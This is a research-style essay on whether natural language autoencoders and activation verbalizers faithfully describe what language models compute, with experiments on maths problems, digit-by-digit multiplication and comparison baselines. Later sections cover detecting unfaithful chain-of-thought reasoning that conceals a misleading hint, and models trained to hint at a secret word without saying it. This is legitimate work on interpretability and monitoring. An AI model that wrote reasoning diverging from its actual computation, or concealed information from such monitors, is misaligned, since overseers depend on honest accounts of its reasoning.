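A description of a calculation should name its steps as well as its result. To test whether NLA descriptions do this, researchers ran publicly available NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 competition problems for school students. The models had to answer immediately, so any reasoning before the answer had to happen without written steps. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 grade the description at the last position before the answer, checking for a solution method, intermediate values, and a coherent route to the answer the model gave.

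Gemma solved only 15 per cent of the problems and Llama 18 per cent. On problems far beyond them, the models may just guess, which would leave nothing to describe. The 123 easiest problems are therefore more informative. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of them. (Qwen's descriptions were of little use throughout.)

| What the description contains | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
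|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, perhaps among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly favoured | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The best example was the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma's description included the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. All three also appeared when the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt. The description for the number of diagonals of an octagon included the correct formula, n(n − 3)/2, and the answer, 20. It is less clear that Gemma used the formula in this case, because it may have memorized both the formula and the answer.

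Other descriptions gave the right general operation but the wrong numbers. On a problem about how many 24-cent cans of soup a dollar will buy, both models correctly answered 4, but Gemma's description gave the calculation as a dollar divided by 25 cents, and Llama's gave it as 166 divided by 4.

Wrong answers are a better test, because an invented explanation is less likely to match the specific mistake the model made. When asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers removed Carmichael numbers from the description and steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, it answered 6.

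The controls weaken the case for this diagnosis. Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without seeing the description. Across 65 promising cases, steering with the problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with the edit for another, randomly chosen problem corrected 10. Apparently, disturbing the activation often sufficed to change a wrong answer, regardless of the edit's content. For Gemma's 763 wrong answers, the graders found only two descriptions that made them reasonably confident about the mistake.

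The researchers also compared the NLAs with two simple baselines. The first, the average activation over all the problems, was closer to the true activations than Qwen's NLA was. Much of Qwen's error was a constant bias, and after correcting for it, most of the reconstructions were closer than the average. But when only the price of the soup changed, the second baseline, an average over the variants, was closer than all three NLAs. Gemma's reconstructions still reflected the change in price to some extent, while Qwen's hardly did. When the error is larger than the difference between two versions of a problem, there is little reason to trust the exact numbers in a description.

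For the other baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions from the problem statement alone. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction of the activation than the real description, but the best of ten gave one as good. A good reconstruction therefore does not rule out that the verbalizer guessed the problem and made up a solution.

An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B wrote much more readable solutions when asked to show each step of the computation. Given the activations over the problem text, it reliably produced fluent reasoning that led to the right answer. It did so about as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle probably did much of this reasoning itself.

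### Multiplying 7 by 24

Another experiment tested multiplication using the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, which describes activations from layer 20. Qwen writes an answer one digit at a time, so the experimenter could get a separate description before each digit. For 7 × 24 = 168, each description contained a different multiplication problem.

| Digit Qwen was about to write | Problem in the description | Where the digit appears |
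|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 12 = 108 | first place |
| 6 | 2 × 8 = 16 | second place |
| 8 | 12 × 14 = 168 | third place |

Taken literally, the descriptions present an algorithm in which Qwen finds a digit by recalling another product that has the right digit in the same place. This would resemble the "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic. Over many problems, the digit in the substitute product matched Qwen's next digit 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the experimenter shuffled the pairs. But the products in the descriptions were rarely correct, which would be strange if Qwen had retrieved them as known facts.

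The experimenter tested whether the digit in the description had any influence by changing it, for example from 6 to 7, running the new text through the reconstructor and putting the result into Qwen. Qwen wrote the intended digit only about 5 per cent of the time. Adding a multiple of the difference instead usually broke Qwen's output before the intended digit appeared.

The evidence from Qwen's mistakes was more favourable. In 137 forward passes where Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the description pointed to the same wrong digit in 88 (64 per cent) and to the correct one in only 1, so the verbalizer was clearly not just solving the problem correctly. However, the experimenter did not separate first mistakes from those that followed an earlier wrong digit in the text. The verbalizer also started out as a copy of Qwen, so it might make the same mistakes if it did the calculation itself.

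Interpretability researchers at Anthropic replied with a patching experiment. They recorded Qwen's activations on many multiplication problems and patched in average activations for a different answer. At layer 20, this hardly ever produced the new answer. The effect grew from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24. The NLA therefore describes activations from a layer where the digit does not yet control the output, which also explains why editing the description had so little effect.

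### Reading the computation or redoing it

The verbalizer can indicate the digit 90.5 per cent of the time, which needs explaining if the digit isn't settled at layer 20. A linear probe on the same layer identified the digit in 50.8 per cent of cases and had it among its top three guesses in 90 per cent. So the activation contains useful information about the answer, but the verbalizer gets more out of it than a linear probe can. The probe did about as well at layer 5, probably before Qwen had done any multiplication, so its success may depend on the numbers in the question.

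The activation enters the verbalizer at its first layer, so the verbalizer has a whole network with which to continue a calculation that the target has only begun. It therefore most likely reads a partial result and completes it. A product such as 9 × 12 = 108 would then signal to the reconstructor that the text is a multiplication and the next digit is 1, rather than record a step in Qwen. The same problem may arise with Gemma. A rough probe could predict the first token of Gemma's answers to the competition problems about 80 per cent of the time at the last layer, but at the layer the NLA reads, the probe did no better than always guessing "1".

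*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether earlier verbalizers, which answer questions about activations, need those activations at all. On a set of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, a verbalizer trained to read Llama-3.1-8B's activations averaged 64 per cent. The same Llama model also averaged 64 per cent when given only the original text and the question. In another test, a separate network reconstructed the text from the activations, and a model that answered from this reconstruction did about as well as the verbalizer on most tasks. High scores on these questions therefore do not show that a verbalizer conveys anything beyond the input.

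To separate information in the target model from information in the verbalizer, Li and colleagues then trained a target on invented facts about invented people. The verbalizers, which had not been trained on these facts, scored zero when asked about them. In a second test, the verbalizer had been trained on such facts and the target had not, so a faithful translation of the target's activations should have contained none of them. One trained verbalizer still gave the invented facts as answers in 12 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the question. Guessing may account for part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizers often appeared to draw on their own training.

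These tools had no reconstructor, so the figures don't apply directly to NLAs, but NLAs have the same underlying problem. It is harder to detect in an NLA because the verbalizer starts with the same knowledge and arithmetic habits as the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on their evaluations too.

One way to test whether a verbalizer reads an answer from the activations or works it out itself is to change the target model after training the verbalizer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to copies of their target models that had since learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. The verbalizers had not learned the secret, so they must have found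 some trace of it in the activations, though they could also have guessed the word from the hints. The same approach would work for multiplication. If Qwen learned to make a systematic error that its verbalizer had never learned, descriptions containing the new wrong digits would be good evidence that the verbalizer reads the activations, and descriptions containing the old digits would show that it did the calculation itself.

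Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found another sign that descriptions can add something to the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period. It did better with NLA descriptions of a few activations than with the text itself under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. A verbalizer that only restated the text would not have helped. But the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could use the clues in the text, so the verbalizer may have inferred some of the answers itself.

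### From the open models to Claude

The poor results for open models may not apply to Anthropic's own NLAs. For Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about themes were true, compared with 7.6 per cent of all claims in the small Qwen experiment. This gap is large, even though the two measures differ and the Qwen NLA had the higher reconstruction score. Larger models can also do more in a single forward pass, so there may be more reasoning for an NLA to describe. Running the competition problems on Claude, with the same invented descriptions and unrelated edits as controls, would be a fair test of this.

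Some weaknesses, however, come from the design, and a larger model would not remove them. The verbalizer is still a capable model that can complete a calculation, and the objective still rewards identification. More training may not help either. Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom works at Anthropic, had Qwen3-8B answer problems from the MATH benchmark immediately and checked whether the NLA's description mentioned a suitable technique. Such mentions became more common over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and then less common, while the reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that naming the technique may help the reconstructor too little to be included in a short description. Their check also accepts any technique that is plausible for the problem and the answer, whether or not Qwen used it.

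Bazzani and Mossing tried several changes to the method. One version reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, which would help with results that form above or below a single chosen layer. It was better at detecting concepts that they had injected at an earlier layer. Rewarding true claims for the last 50 rounds made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. None of the changes helped the NLA indicate whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. A description of a procedure has to support predictions about what the model would have done with a different prompt, and Bazzani and Mossing suspect that a single activation contains little information about this.

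### Comparing readouts with written reasoning

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents VERITAS, a four-step method that uses internal readouts to judge whether a written chain of thought is faithful. The readouts come from the Jacobian lens instead of an NLA.

1. It runs a question and its written reasoning through an open model and records activations at the ends of sentences and clauses.
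2. It divides the reasoning into five equal stretches and compares faithful with unfaithful examples at each layer.
3. It uses the lens to find words whose directions distinguish the two groups, such as "text", "provided" and "assess".
4. A simple classifier learns from how strongly these words are present, where they appear and how they change.

On five datasets, VERITAS averaged 74.9 per cent balanced accuracy with Qwen3-4B and 73.7 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give 50. The best competing methods averaged 65.5 and 64.4 per cent. VERITAS scored highest on one dataset, at about 85 to 88 per cent, and lowest on biomedical questions, at 62 to 64 per cent.

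The labels limit what can be concluded from these figures. In the dataset with the best results, every answer followed a misleading hint, and the reasoning counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. In the others, experts labelled the reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. Neither kind of label requires comparing the written steps with the steps inside a network.

Most of the reasoning also came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen and Llama only read it, so their activations reflect how they processed text that other models wrote. The classifier can still be useful for detecting unfaithful reasoning, which may differ from faithful reasoning in ways that affect the activations of a model reading it. But to test whether a model's written steps match its own computation, researchers would have to record that model's activations while it was writing them.
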